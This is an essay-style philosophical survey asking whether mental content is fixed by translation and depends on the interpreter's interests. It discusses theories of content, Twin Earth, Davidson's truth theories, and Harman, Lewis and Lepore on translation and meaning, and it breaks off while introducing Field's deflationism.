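# Is mental content fixed by translation, and does it depend on the interpreter's interests?

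## What a theory of mental content has to explain

Mental content is what a mental state, such as a belief or desire, represents or is about. A belief that spring is coming is about spring, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. Puddles and rocks are not about anything, and it is far from obvious how a brain, which is also a physical object, can have states that are. Much of the philosophy of mental content tries to explain this. Another part concerns what people do when they report someone else's thoughts.

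People who report what someone else thinks have to use some language, normally their own. In *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind* (1999), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that an objective description of how people use their words is not enough to establish what the words mean, and that translation is also needed. The philosopher Stephen Stich held that a belief report describes a thought by its similarity to the speaker's sentence, and that the standard of similarity changes with the speaker's purposes. Philosophers dispute both conclusions. The dispute also bears on machine learning, where researchers now use English words to label states inside neural networks.

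### A belief about a dog

Suppose that Marta, who speaks only Polish, looks out of her kitchen window and comes to believe that there is a dog in the garden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind would accept that she now has something in her head that stands for the situation outside, which she can store and recall later. This is a representation, meaning an internal state or structure that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Marta's belief is mistaken if the animal is a fox. By contrast, smoke in a forest is a sign of fire, but it isn't mistaken if there is no fire. Engineers often use the word "representation" more loosely. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren 2026) explains that in machine learning the word covers any way in which a model encodes data internally so that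 it can compute with them, whereas philosophers usually want more than a state that tracks some feature of the world.

The content of Marta's belief is that there is a dog in the garden. The belief's vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries this content, presumably some pattern in her neurons. The vehicle is inside her skull, but the content is about an animal several metres away. Her neighbour may believe the same thing with a differently wired brain, so the same content can have different vehicles.

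Marta can also think that the dog is barking, or that her sister is afraid of dogs. A concept is a reusable component of thoughts. Marta's concept of a dog is the component that all her thoughts about dogs share. Jerry Fodor argued for such components by pointing out that abilities to think come in groups. Anyone who can think that dogs are dull and cats are splendid can normally also think that cats are dull and dogs are splendid, as one would expect if thoughts have parts that recombine. An organism could instead have one internal state for "it is raining" and another for "it is raining and cold", with no parts shared between the two states.

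A truth condition is how the world must be for a sentence or belief to be true. Marta's belief is true if there is a dog in the garden and false if there is not. Whether the animal turns out to be a dog or a fox affects whether her belief is true, but not what its truth condition is.

"Marta believes that there is a dog in the garden" is an ascription, a statement of what someone or something believes, means or represents. The sentence after "that" is the content sentence. It is in English, which Marta does not speak. English is the home language here, meaning the language of the person making the ascription, as that person now uses it.

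### Two questions

A theory of mental content has to explain what makes Marta's state have the content it has. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, asks in virtue of what natural, scientifically accessible facts a man's judgement that the sun is bright has that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of why a state has any content at all from the question of why it has this content rather than some other. Most of the debate has been about the second question.

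What we say about Marta's state when we report its content is a separate question. Philosophers of language draw a related distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* illustrates with an anthropologist studying the table manners of a distant tribe. She can describe the tribe's manners, or she can ask how any group comes to have the manners it has, and she may finish the description before she starts on the explanation. But if she writes that the tribe considers some act rude, we can still ask whether she has stated a fact about the tribe alone or compared its practice with what counts as rude at home. Belief reports raise the same kind of question.

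People ascribe mental states without any theory of what gives those states their content. Bill can think that Mavis knows today is Tuesday without thinking anything about the biological functions of her brain, even if those functions turn out to give her state its content. Similarly, people recognised water before anyone knew its chemistry.

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell gave the classical account of what an ascription means. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes it, an ascription relates a thinker to a proposition, an abstract item that belongs to no particular language. Galileo might have said "La terra si muove" where an English speaker says "the earth moves", but both would have expressed the same proposition, so an English speaker can report Galileo's belief. On this account, two sentences translate each other because they express the same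 proposition. But Frege placed propositions outside space, time and the mind, which makes it hard to see how anybody could grasp them, and by 1918 Russell had decided that "obviously propositions are nothing".

Any account of reports also has to explain why their truth can depend on wording. If every animal with a heart also has a kidney, then "cordate" (an animal with a heart) and "renate" (an animal with a kidney) apply to the same animals. John surely believes that all cordates are cordates, but he may have no opinion on whether all cordates are renates. So replacing one word in a content sentence with another that applies to exactly the same animals can turn a true report into a false one.

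### What gives a state its content

Causal theories start from the idea that Marta's state is about dogs because dogs cause it. In informational versions, which Fred Dretske developed in the 1980s, the state carries information about dogs because it reliably occurs when dogs are present. In its simplest form, the idea makes error impossible. On a foggy evening a fox may put Marta into the same state, and if the content is whatever causes the state, the content is *dog or fox* and she has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A blow to the head could raise the same difficulty, and so does the pattern of light on Marta's retina, through which every dog she sees causes her belief. One repair counts only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light. Fodor's own repair excludes foxes because they trigger the state only because dogs do, while dogs would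 trigger it even if foxes never did. No repair has won general agreement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, and the recurring complaint is that the repairs tacitly presuppose facts about meaning.

Teleological theories appeal to biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails, because earlier hearts pumped blood and natural selection favoured animals that had them. Similarly, a state might have the function of indicating dogs even when a fox sets it off, which then counts as an error. Dretske's example is a marine bacterium whose internal magnets guide it downwards in the northern hemisphere, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to it. One might say that the magnets have the function of indicating where the safe water is. Evolution cannot have supplied a function for every human concept, so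 several of these theories let learning confer functions too. A well-known objection comes from Donald Davidson, who in 1987 imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. This Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so on the classical versions of the theory his states have no content, although he is physically just like someone whose states do. Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no content at first, but adds that he acquires contents as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. Landau and Keren recommend this response for artificial systems.

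Structural theories base representation on an abstract kind of resemblance. The marks on a town map look nothing like churches and stations, but the distances between the marks correspond to the distances between the buildings. Marta's mental states might represent animals in a similar way if her state for dogs is closer to her state for wolves than to her state for snails, just as dogs are more similar to wolves than to snails. But resemblance isn't enough for representation, because it runs in both directions, while Marta's belief represents the dog without the dog representing her belief. Dennis Stampe added the case of a photograph of one of two identical twins. It resembles both women equally but is a photograph of only one of them, apparently because she was the one in front of the camera. Some theorists therefore count a structural match as representation only if a cognitive system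 has the function of exploiting it.

On conceptual role theories, a concept gets its content from the part it plays in perception, inference and action. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) describes this as an extension of the older view that a word's meaning is its use. The extension also covers uses inside a brain or a computer, and the effects a thought would have had in different circumstances. In an example from Mandik (2011), a state might be about dogs because of its links to thoughts about mammals, domestication and barking. The approach suits words such as "and" and "not", since it is hard to find any object that could cause us to use them. Its difficulty is that no two people draw quite the same inferences. If Marta thinks that a strange dog brings bad luck and her neighbour does not, then either they have different concepts of a dog, or two people can share a concept when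 its roles in their thinking are similar enough.

### Twin Earth

In 1975 Hilary Putnam described a case that changed how philosophers think about all of these theories. In it, a planet is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like H2O. Oscar lives on Earth. Twin-Oscar lives on the other planet and is internally identical to him, apart from the water in their bodies. Neither knows any chemistry. Each looks at a glass and forms a belief he would express as "there is water in that glass". Oscar's belief is true if the glass holds H2O, and twin-Oscar's is true if it holds XYZ. If a traveller secretly filled twin-Oscar's glass with H2O from Earth, his belief would be false. So a belief's truth conditions seem to depend on the thinker's surroundings as well as on what is in the thinker's head.

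Causal and teleological theories fit this result easily, since a different liquid caused the beliefs on each planet. A theory that confines conceptual role to the head does not fit it, because the two men's concepts would have the same role. Harman avoids this problem by describing a concept's role in relation to an environment that counts as normal for the thinker, so that the role includes the liquid in the rivers. The encyclopedia entry *Content, Mental* reports that others, including Fodor, accept Putnam's result and add that the two beliefs also share a "narrow" content that does not depend on surroundings. They hold this partly because they think two people who are alike on the inside must have the same mental life.

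### The translation claim and the interest-relativity claim

An English speaker from Earth reports that twin-Oscar believes there is water in his glass. The report looks fine as an explanation of why he reaches for the glass when thirsty, but wrong as a statement of what would make his belief true, since the English word "water" applies to H2O and not to XYZ. This raises two questions, each of which has a separate claim associated with it. The first is how the speaker uses the word "water" in the report, and the second is whether there is a single answer to whether the report is correct.

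The translation claim is that saying what a representation means consists in matching it with an expression of the home language. This goes beyond the undisputed point that English speakers use English to report beliefs. The claim is that nothing else could replace the match, including naming a proposition or stating a truth condition (as in Davidson's proposal that a theory of truth for a language can serve as its theory of meaning). A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief illustrates the idea. A robot stores a sentence in machine language, and the entry conveys the sentence's meaning by giving its English translation, "the chemical formula for water is H2O".

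This claim is about stating content, and it leaves open what gives a mental state its content. Harman thinks both that meaning depends on conceptual role and that even a complete description of roles leaves out what translation supplies. The claim also does not imply that Marta's belief had no content until an English speaker reported it.

The interest-relativity claim is that whether an ascription is correct depends partly on the purposes of those who make or assess it. This is stronger than the obvious point that purposes influence which ascriptions people make. It means that two people who know all the same facts about a thinker could disagree about an ascription without either being wrong, because they want it for different things. The dependence is only partial, since no ordinary purpose makes it correct to say that Marta, looking at her dog, believes that the moon is made of iron.

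Someone can hold either one without the other, but the claim that translation fixes mental content fits naturally with the claim that content depends on the interpreter's interests, as in Stich's account of belief reports. If a report matches a thought with a sentence by similarity, someone has to decide which similarities count.

| | Correctness depends partly on purposes | Correctness does not depend on purposes |
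|---|---|---|
| **Saying what a state means is matching it with a home-language expression** | The right sentence is one that is similar enough to the thought in the respects that matter for the purpose at hand (Stich) | One sentence is the right match whatever anyone wants from it, for instance because its conceptual role is closest overall |
| **Saying what a state means is something other than matching** | An ascription states what the state indicates, and purposes settle which link in the causal chain counts | An ascription relates the thinker to a proposition, truly or falsely, whatever anyone's purposes (Frege, early Russell) |

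Someone who holds the position in the top right cell needs a reason to think that the facts single out one match. W. V. Quine denied that they do. According to his thesis of the indeterminacy of translation, incompatible translations can fit all the facts equally well. Harman rejects this thesis, which removes one obstacle to the position but does not establish it, because a match based on similarity could still vary with the interpreter's purposes.

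The view in the bottom left cell is less familiar. When Marta looks at the dog, a single state of her visual system may track both the dog and the dark shape it casts on her retina. A scientist studying early vision may report that the state represents a dark shape, while Marta's neighbour, who keeps hens and wants to know what is in the garden, would report that it represents a dog. On this view, both reports can be correct, each for its own purpose. Each picks out something the state depends on, and neither is a translation.

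## Whether knowing truth conditions is knowing meaning

Donald Davidson's account of meaning rivals the translation claim. Davidson thought one could give the meaning of every Polish sentence by stating when it would be true. Harman replied that, for most words, we learn nothing more about meaning from such a statement than from a translation. David Lewis made nearly the opposite complaint about linguists who explained meaning by translation. He thought they had left out truth conditions and so hadn't begun to do semantics.

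### Davidson's proposal

Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, started from the fact that people who master a finite vocabulary and a finite set of rules can understand sentences they have never met. A theory of meaning should therefore show how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words. One way is to assign each word an entity as its meaning, but Davidson found that these entities did not help explain this dependence. For example, two rules settle what each phrase refers to in the series "Annette", "the father of Annette", "the father of the father of Annette", and so on. "Annette" refers to Annette, and "the father of" followed by another of the phrases refers to the father of whoever that phrase refers to. Neither rule assigns an entity to "the father of".

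He wanted something similar for sentences. A theory could try to yield statements of the form "*s* means that *p*", but the words "means that" behave as awkwardly as "believes that" does in the case of John and the renates. Davidson suspected that explaining their logic would raise the very problems that the theory was meant to solve. He replaced them with "is true if and only if". A theory of meaning for a language then has to yield, for every sentence *s* of the language, a theorem of the form

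*s* is true if and only if *p*

where *p* is *s* itself or a translation of it into the language in which the theorist writes. Logicians call the theorist's language the metalanguage. Here it is the home language. Alfred Tarski, a logician, had used the same requirement as a test for definitions of truth in formal languages.

Suppose we cut Marta's Polish down to two words, the dog's name "Burek" and the verb "szczeka" ("barks"). A truth theory for this fragment needs three axioms:

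1. "Burek" refers to Burek.
2. "Szczeka" applies to a thing if and only if it barks.
3. A name followed by a verb is a sentence, which is true if and only if the verb applies to what the name refers to.

By the third axiom, "Burek szczeka" is true if and only if "szczeka" applies to what "Burek" refers to. By the first axiom, "Burek" refers to Burek. By the second, "szczeka" applies to Burek if and only if Burek barks. So "Burek szczeka" is true if and only if Burek barks.

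This is a laborious way to deal with one sentence, but with a hundred names and a hundred verbs the same kind of theory has 201 axioms and yields 10,000 theorems. If we add a word for "and", the number of theorems is unlimited. Davidson regarded such a theory as empirical. For a foreign language, the theorist finds out which sentences the speakers hold true and, following a principle of charity, looks for a theory that pairs them as far as possible with sentences she holds true herself.

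### Snow, grass and arithmetic

"If and only if" requires only that both sides have the same truth value. Snow is white and grass is green, so "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green. Someone who knew only this would not know what "Snow is white" means.

Davidson discussed this example himself and was not very worried by it. A theory has to derive its theorems from axioms about words and get every sentence right, so he found it hard to see how a successful theory could include the grass theorem. Deriving it would apparently require axioms on which "snow" refers to grass and "white" applies to green things. But Scott Soames (1992) explains in *Truth, Meaning, and Understanding* that such axioms also yield false theorems, for instance that "Snow is grass" is true if and only if grass is grass.

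John Foster showed in 1976 that this defence fails. Soames illustrates the point with the fact, proved by Kurt Gödel, that arithmetic is incomplete. (Roughly, no consistent set of axioms that a machine could list settles every question of arithmetic.) In the toy language, we could replace the second axiom with the axiom that "szczeka" applies to a thing if and only if it barks and arithmetic is incomplete. The new axiom is true, since the added clause is true and so doesn't change which animals the verb applies to. The same derivation now gives the theorem that "Burek szczeka" is true if and only if Burek barks and arithmetic is incomplete. Changing the axiom for every Polish verb in this way would produce a theory that has no false theorems but doesn't give the meaning of any sentence.

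Foster's second point applies even to a theory whose theorems all give good translations. Soames imagines Maria, who knows that "Firenze è una bella città" is true in Italian if and only if Florence is a beautiful city. She also knows that arithmetic is incomplete. She can't tell from the truth theory whether the sentence means that Florence is a beautiful city or that Florence is a beautiful city and arithmetic is incomplete. If she has this doubt about every sentence, she doesn't understand Italian, although she knows a correct truth theory for it.

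Several attempts to close the gap appeal to what speakers must know. Nobody has to know about the incompleteness of arithmetic to speak Italian, so perhaps a theory of meaning should contain only what a speaker needs to know to understand the language. A variant, which Soames draws from remarks by James Higginbotham, appeals to what speakers expect one another to know. Both versions rule out the theorem about arithmetic. But ordinary speakers don't seem to need the technical axioms of a full truth theory either, and no truth theory entails what Maria doesn't know, which is that the sentence means that Florence is a beautiful city.

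A more direct repair, which Foster discussed and Davidson endorsed, is to tell Maria that the theory is translational. She then knows that some theory whose theorems have translations on their right-hand sides states that the Italian sentence is true if and only if Florence is a beautiful city. She can infer that the sentence means that Florence is a beautiful city. Soames objects that a truth theory yields many theorems for each sentence. Along with the theorem about Florence, it yields another that adds "and either it is raining or it is not" to the right-hand side. Maria needs to know which theorem contains the translation. To tell her, the theorist might single out one standard form of derivation, such as the three steps for "Burek szczeka".

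His other objection seems to me harder to answer.

  

Truth contributes nothing to Maria's inference. She relies only on the guarantee that the right-hand sentence translates the Italian one, so she can still reach the right conclusion if we replace "true" with "false" throughout the theory. On this repair, information about translation is what makes a truth theory sufficient for understanding.

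Defenders of the translation claim can use this result, but Soames draws a different conclusion. He thinks a semantic theory should pair each sentence with the proposition it expresses, and may describe that proposition in theoretical terms. His sample description for "Someone loves Nixon" is an ordered pair consisting of the property of being sometimes true and a function that takes each person to the proposition that this person loves Nixon. He grants that someone could know this description without understanding the sentence, and vice versa. In his view, a semantic theory doesn't have to provide understanding. His position is coherent, and the description does specify a meaning without translating anything, but it would be little help to a neighbour who wants to know what Marta thinks.

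### Harman's argument

In *Meaning and Semantics* (1974), published two years before Foster's paper, Harman asks whether we can learn anything about meaning from a truth theory for a language that we would not learn from a method of translating the language.

1. A statement of truth conditions gives someone the meaning of a sentence only if she already understands the words that state the condition. Harman takes an example from David Wiggins, the line "All mimsy were the borogoves" from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Anyone can work out that it is true if and only if all mimsy were the borogoves, and still have no idea what it means.
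2. The truth theorist must therefore write in a language that the reader already understands. But a translation into that language would tell the reader just as much.
3. We can convert translations into theorems and back. Given a mechanical procedure for translating Polish into English, we can write a theorem for each Polish sentence and adopt all of these theorems, infinitely many of them, as the axioms of a truth theory. Given the theorems, we can read off the translations.
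4. So if a truth theory tells us more than a translation does, the extra must lie in the axioms about words from which a finite theory derives its theorems.
5. Those axioms shed light on logical words and logical structure, but they can't do the same for other words.

The exception for logical words rests on Harman's view that meaning depends on conceptual role. Much of the role of a word like "and" lies in logical implication, which Harman defines by truth and form. One sentence logically implies another if, whenever a sentence of the first form is true, the corresponding sentence of the second form is also true. We can add the Polish word "i" ("and") to the toy language with the axiom that two sentences joined by "i" form a sentence that is true if and only if both are true. It follows that "Burek szczeka i Azor szczeka" implies "Azor szczeka", and the same holds for any other names and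 verbs. An infinite list of theorems without this axiom would not specify what "i" does. The axiom for "szczeka", by contrast, only pairs it with "barks" and leaves out what would count as evidence of barking and what one could infer from it.

Harman checked this against theories that do seem to reveal something about meaning. Davidson had analysed "John walks in the rain" as the claim that there is an event that is a walking by John and is in the rain, from which "John walks" follows by ordinary logic. This analysis shows the sentence's logical form but doesn't explain what events are or how to find out whether one has happened. Saul Kripke's treatment of "possible" and "necessary" similarly relies on possible worlds, which a truth theory cannot explain.

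Davidson had already conceded much of this. He wrote that his theory makes no progress on what individual words mean. For example, "Bardot is good" is true if and only if Bardot is good, and anything mysterious about "good" on the left is equally mysterious on the right. He thought it useful to separate questions of logical form from the analysis of single concepts. Gasparri (2014) is harsher, arguing in *Lexical Meaning in Truth-Conditional Semantics* that this treatment of words is inconsistent with the usual assumption that truth theories are semantic theories in the proper sense.

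An obvious reply to Harman is that anyone who understands "Snow is white" knows when it would be true, which suggests that meaning and truth conditions are closely connected. Harman agreed that they are connected, but said the connection comes from the meaning of "true". Someone who understands the sentence, and knows that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, can work out its truth condition from what she already understands.

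Lewis had a different argument for a connection, based on communication. In 1969 he proposed that speakers of a language follow a convention of trying to say only what is true in it. Harman answered that people who try to say what is true say what they believe, so the convention would connect sentences with beliefs. Even a connection with beliefs is too narrow, since people who joke or tell stories use the same conventions without believing what they say. Harman concluded that the conventions connect sentences with thoughts, which he identified by their conceptual roles.

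The conversion of translations into theorems and back looks like the most doubtful step. It works for "Burek szczeka" but not for sentences with words like "I". The English translation of Marta's "Jestem zmęczona" is "I am tired", which does not by itself settle who has to be tired for her sentence to be true. Davidson proposed that a truth theory should handle such sentences by mentioning the speaker and the time. On his proposal, "I am tired", as spoken by a person at a time, is true if and only if that person is tired at that time. If Marta speaks at noon, her sentence is true if and only if she is tired at noon. *Disquotation, Translation, and Context-Dependence* argues that appeals to translation cannot solve the problem that such sentences pose for some theories of truth, and also rejects translation as an alternative to semantics.

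A defender of translation can point out that no competent reporter would say "Marta believes that I am tired". The reporter would change the pronoun, and her content sentence would then match Marta's sentence as used on that occasion. This seems to describe correctly what reporters do, but the change follows a rule about whom "I" refers to, and that rule isn't itself a translation. So the translation claim needs a theory of reference as a supplement, at least for words like "I".

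### Lewis's objection to translation

In *General Semantics*, Lewis (1970) criticized a theory by Jerrold Katz and Paul Postal that explained the meanings of English sentences by assigning them "semantic markers", which are symbols in an artificial language Lewis called "Semantic Markerese". He objected that we can know how to translate an English sentence into Markerese without knowing under what conditions the sentence would be true. Translating it into Latin might work just as well. "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics," he wrote. Pairing symbols with other symbols leaves out their relations to things such as snow and dogs.

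Fodor, who had developed a theory of this kind with Katz, replied in 1975 that "we've all gotta use words when we talk". No semantic theory, he argued, can guarantee that its readers will find its formulas intelligible, so a theorist who states truth conditions is no better off. The philosopher Ernest Lepore, in *Conditions on Understanding Language*, recounts the answer that he and Barry Loewer gave in 1981. They thought that Fodor had missed the difference between statements like these two:

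- "Sta nevicando" in Italian translates "It is snowing" in English.
- "Sta nevicando" in Italian means that it is snowing.

A Japanese speaker who knows neither Italian nor English could learn from a reliable friend that the first statement is true, and still not know what either quoted sentence means. But if she knows what the second statement expresses, she knows that the Italian sentence is about snow. She doesn't need to know English for this, just as Galileo didn't need to know it for us to report truly that he said the earth moves. The first statement mentions an English sentence, while the second uses one. Lepore points to a grammatical sign of this difference: we can't add "in English" to the end of the second statement, because "it is snowing in English" makes no sense.

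This is a problem for a careless version of the translation claim, on which "Marta believes that there is a dog in the garden" means that her belief translates a certain English sentence. If that were right, the Japanese speaker could know that the report was true without knowing what Marta believes. To avoid this, a defender of the translation claim should say that reporters match Marta's belief with an English sentence by using that sentence, and that they rely on their understanding of it.

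### Whether the objections apply to their authors

Lewis held that a sentence's meaning determines whether it is true in any possible state of affairs, at any time and place and for any speaker. He represented this part of meaning as a function, which for "Snow is white" gives the value *true* in exactly those circumstances where snow is white. This description uses the English words "snow" and "white", so a reader who doesn't know them learns nothing from it. Lewis also argued that no language can serve as the metalanguage for its own semantics, so every such theory does not cover the theorist's own language.

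Harman's point about understanding the metalanguage therefore applies to Lewis too, but Lewis's objection to Markerese doesn't apply to his own theory. A chemistry textbook is about molecules even though it is useless to people who can't read its language. Similarly, Lewis's function concerns snow, whereas a translation into Markerese concerns only symbols. Lewis admitted that his theory has a different gap. "All dogs are dogs" and "Either it is snowing or it is not" differ in meaning, but they have the same function because both are true in all circumstances.

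Harman's standard raises a problem for his own exception for logical words. The axiom for "i" uses the English word "both", and someone with no grasp of "and" could hardly learn anything from it. If the test is whether an axiom can teach a meaning to someone who doesn't already have it, the axiom for "i" fails along with the one for "szczeka". Harman can answer that the axiom's purpose is to specify a logical role, which it does without any information about dogs. But this answer assumes that meaning is conceptual role, so it gives a philosopher who rejects that assumption no reason to treat logical words differently.

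Lewis would also object to Harman that a translation into English helps us only because we understand English, and on his view understanding English must include knowing when its sentences are true. According to Lepore, Harman replies that we simply have our thoughts and don't have to understand them, and that people who think in English don't first interpret an English sentence in their heads. Soames lends support to this reply by arguing that a truth theory stored in the head would help a speaker only if she already understood the symbols it was stored in. In that case, any mechanical pairing of heard sentences with those symbols would do.

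Lepore thinks that such a pairing is not enough for understanding. He imagines Massimo hearing Maria say "Sta nevicando" and finding himself believing, correctly, that she said it was snowing. Massimo has no beliefs about what her words mean, so he can't say why he believes this. Someone who knew no Italian but happened to form the same belief could explain it equally well. Lepore concludes that Massimo doesn't understand Italian, because understanding requires a reason for one's beliefs about what others say, and only another belief can be such a reason. He admits that he knows no argument for this last principle in general. It is open to doubt, since people don't need a further belief as a reason for thinking they are in pain.

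Even if the principle is right, it doesn't restore all of Davidson's theory. Lepore grants that Massimo's belief would be justified if he believed that "Sta nevicando" means that it is snowing and that Maria had asserted it. The argument doesn't show that Massimo also needs an axiom about the word "neve" ("snow"). The belief he does need connects an Italian sentence with a thought about snow that he can already have, and a defender of the translation claim can accept that he needs it.

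## Meaning defined from one's own language outward

The sentence "'Królik' means rabbit" connects a Polish word with something an English speaker can already think about. A defender of the translation claim has to explain what "means" contributes to this sentence without relying on truth conditions. In *Immanent and transcendent approaches to the theory of meaning*, Harman (1990) gave an explanation that starts with the speaker's own words and extends to other people's words by translation.

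### From "rabbit" to "królik"

Harman took the terms "immanent" and "transcendent" from Quine. We explain an immanent notion for a single language, while a transcendent notion applies to the expressions of any language. For example, the notion of a "der" word, a German noun that takes the article "der", is immanent because it makes no sense to ask which Japanese nouns are "der" words. The notion of a word is transcendent, since we can ask of any language what its words are. Tarski's definitions of truth are immanent, because each covers a single language.

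Harman first introduces an immanent notion of meaning, written "meansᵢ", with a schema that has a gap for an expression of the home language:

"E" meansᵢ E

So "rabbit" meansᵢ rabbit, "eat" meansᵢ eat and "not" meansᵢ not. He then defines a transcendent notion, "meansₜ". An expression of any language meansₜ E if and only if its translation into our language meansᵢ E. Applied to Marta's word, the construction goes as follows:

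1. By the schema, "rabbit" meansᵢ rabbit.
2. "Królik" translates into English as "rabbit".
3. So "królik" meansₜ rabbit.

Only the second step depends on facts about Polish. Harman also assumes that translating English into itself leaves every word unchanged, so "rabbit" also meansₜ rabbit.

One might object that "'Rabbit' means rabbit" now looks like a statement that could not have been false, although English speakers might easily have used the word for hares. On the transcendent notion, however, English as people would then have spoken it counts as another language. Its word "rabbit" translates into our word "hare", so it would have meantₜ hare.

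The schema also needs a restriction on what can fill the gap. Otherwise, it would follow that "there in all different in but" means there in all different in but. Harman suggests listing the permitted words and grammatical constructions. He can't simply admit all meaningful expressions, because the schema is supposed to explain what it is to have a meaning.

### What is the something that "rabbit" means?

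If Marta fed a rabbit, she fed something. Does "'Rabbit' meansᵢ rabbit" similarly imply that "rabbit" meansᵢ something? If it does, that thing might be a kind of animal, a property, a concept or a word, and the schema doesn't specify which. A defender of the translation claim can't comfortably choose an abstract meaning that belongs to no particular language, because that would bring back the view of Frege and the early Russell.

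Harman says the simplest answer is that the something is the word "rabbit" itself. On this proposal, "means" is short for the name of a relation between expressions plus a pair of quotation marks, and every English expression has this relation to itself. Barry Stroud pointed out to him that "'Nothing' means nothing" then has two readings. It is true if it relates the word "nothing" to itself, and false if it denies that "nothing" has this relation to any expression. Harman therefore distinguishes a use of "means" that supplies quotation marks from one that does not.

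Lepore's objection applies to this proposal. His Japanese speaker could know that the two words are related without knowing that "królik" has anything to do with rabbits.

In 1974 the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave a better answer. He thought that "means" classifies words by their role. A chess bishop can be carved ivory or a bottle top, and it is a bishop because of how the players move it. Sellars wrote dots around a word to form a general term for everything that plays the same role. A ·rabbit· is any word, in any language, that does what "rabbit" does in ours, and "'Królik' means rabbit" classifies the Polish word as a ·rabbit·. On this account "means" works much like "is a", and we don't need to look for a further object that is the meaning. The English word serves as a sample of the role. The Japanese speaker may learn that the two words have the same role, but she won't know which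 role it is until she can use one of them, or a word of her own that has it.

To classify words in this way, we have to separate different uses of the same word. "Rabbit" is also an English verb, as when someone rabbits on about a holiday, and "królik" translates only the noun. We would naturally say that a ·rabbit· is a word with the same sense as the noun. But "sense" is another word for meaning, so the account risks being circular.

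Quine had suggested a way out in 1953. He stopped treating meanings as objects and kept only the notions of synonymy (having the same meaning) and significance (having a meaning at all). Harman adapts this by treating the relation in his schema as synonymy and defining a significant expression as one that is synonymous with itself. This is not circular if we can explain synonymy in terms of how people use expressions, without mentioning sense. But such an explanation would apply to every language, so the immanent notion would depend on a transcendent one.

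### The operator N

If we can describe how the speakers of any language use their words, it is no longer clear why we need translation. Harman takes seriously the possibility that we don't, since he thinks that the use of a word like "and" gives it its meaning. This use is psychological as well as logical. People who accept "Burek and Azor are barking" see immediately that Azor is barking, but they may need a moment to draw the same conclusion from the equivalent sentence "It is not the case that either Burek is not barking or Azor is not barking".

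He then describes the use of an operator N, which turns any sentence A into another sentence N(A), by two rules:

1. A and N(A) immediately exclude each other.
2. Whatever immediately excludes one of them immediately implies the other.

Harman is inclined to think that N means "not", but he doubts that this is obvious from the rules. Suppose, for example, that A is "Burek is barking". "Burek is silent" and "Burek died last year" both exclude A, so by the second rule each implies N(A). N(A) therefore can't be as specific as either of these sentences. It has to follow from anything that rules out Burek's barking, as "Burek is not barking" does.

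The second rule also makes two Ns cancel out, as two negations do in classical logic. By the first rule, N(N(A)) excludes N(A), so by the second it implies A. Two negations don't cancel out in intuitionistic logic, where showing that the denial of a mathematical claim leads to a contradiction is not enough to prove the claim. For intuitionistic negation we would keep only half of the second rule, that whatever excludes A implies N(A). The two kinds of negation are easy to confuse. Harman reports that he once accepted a somewhat different account of how we use "not", until Soames pointed out that it fitted intuitionistic negation better. So even an expert could believe that a description of a word's use fitted his own word "not" and be wrong.

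Harman concludes that to understand an expression, we need an expression of our own with the same use, not just a description of that use. He says he got little from the rules for the intuitionistic connectives, and that one way to understand the connectives is to practise until using them is second nature. We learn the concepts of physics in the same way. Harman calls this knowing the use "from the inside".

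An opponent could reply that the two rules do not fully describe the use of N. Harman himself thinks that whether an expression is classical or intuitionistic negation may depend on what other expressions the language contains, and the rules cover only N. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it is hard to see how rules for fifty more operators, each named by a letter, would help a reader who had not yet connected any of them with a word she uses.

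### Understanding other people

Harman regarded his argument as a version of an older one about the social sciences. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey held that these sciences need a kind of empathetic understanding, *Verstehen*, which the methods of natural science can't provide. Harman imagines a group whose members stand up every day at about six o'clock and turn in a circle five times. An observer might predict this with great confidence and still not know whether it is a religious ritual, mild exercise or a way of getting water out of their ears. Thomas Nagel made the related point that no amount of objective research would let a person blind from birth know what it is like to see something red.

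According to Harman, understanding a foreign word is similar, because in both cases we look for something of our own that corresponds to what the other person has. His example of the group supports this less well than N does. The observer doesn't know what the members believe or hope to achieve, but she could find out by asking them. Positivists, who think that objective methods are enough for social science, would say that what an action means to people is simply a psychological fact of this kind. With N, the reader may already have all the relevant rules and still fail to recognise the word.

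### Translation needs a standard

Translation alone can't account for meaning either. "Rabbit" is a correct translation of "królik" and "carrot" is not, and something must make this so. Saying that "królik" and "rabbit" have the same transcendent meaning would be circular, because Harman defines transcendent meaning by translation. He therefore accepts that we need an independent standard of similarity in use that applies to all languages, which a purely immanent approach lacks. He thinks a purely transcendent approach provides this standard but doesn't tell us what any expression means, so an adequate theory has to combine the two approaches.

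Harman compares two candidates for part of this standard. Quine's principle of charity favours the translation that makes foreign speakers agree with us as far as possible. Davidson's, on Harman's reading, favours the interpretation that makes as much as possible of what they say and believe true. The two usually give the same result, since we take our own beliefs to be true, but they can differ. Suppose an English reporter wrongly believes that rabbits are rodents, while Marta says that a "królik" is not a "gryzoń", the Polish word for a rodent. On the usual translation she disagrees with the reporter but says something true, so her remark counts against that translation by Quine's principle and for it by Davidson's, although the reporter could not notice the difference. Richard Grandy argued in 1973 that both principles are too crude, because we should expect people to believe what would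 be reasonable in their situation, including some falsehoods. If Marta also took rabbits for rodents, that would be an understandable mistake and no reason to look for another translation.

### Field's deflationism

Hartry Field applied a similar construction to truth. He is a deflationist, which means roughly that he thinks there is nothing more to the truth of "Snow is white" than snow's being white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) explains that most deflationists think we have the word "true" mainly because it lets us generalise. For example, we can say that everything Smith says is true without repeating each statement.

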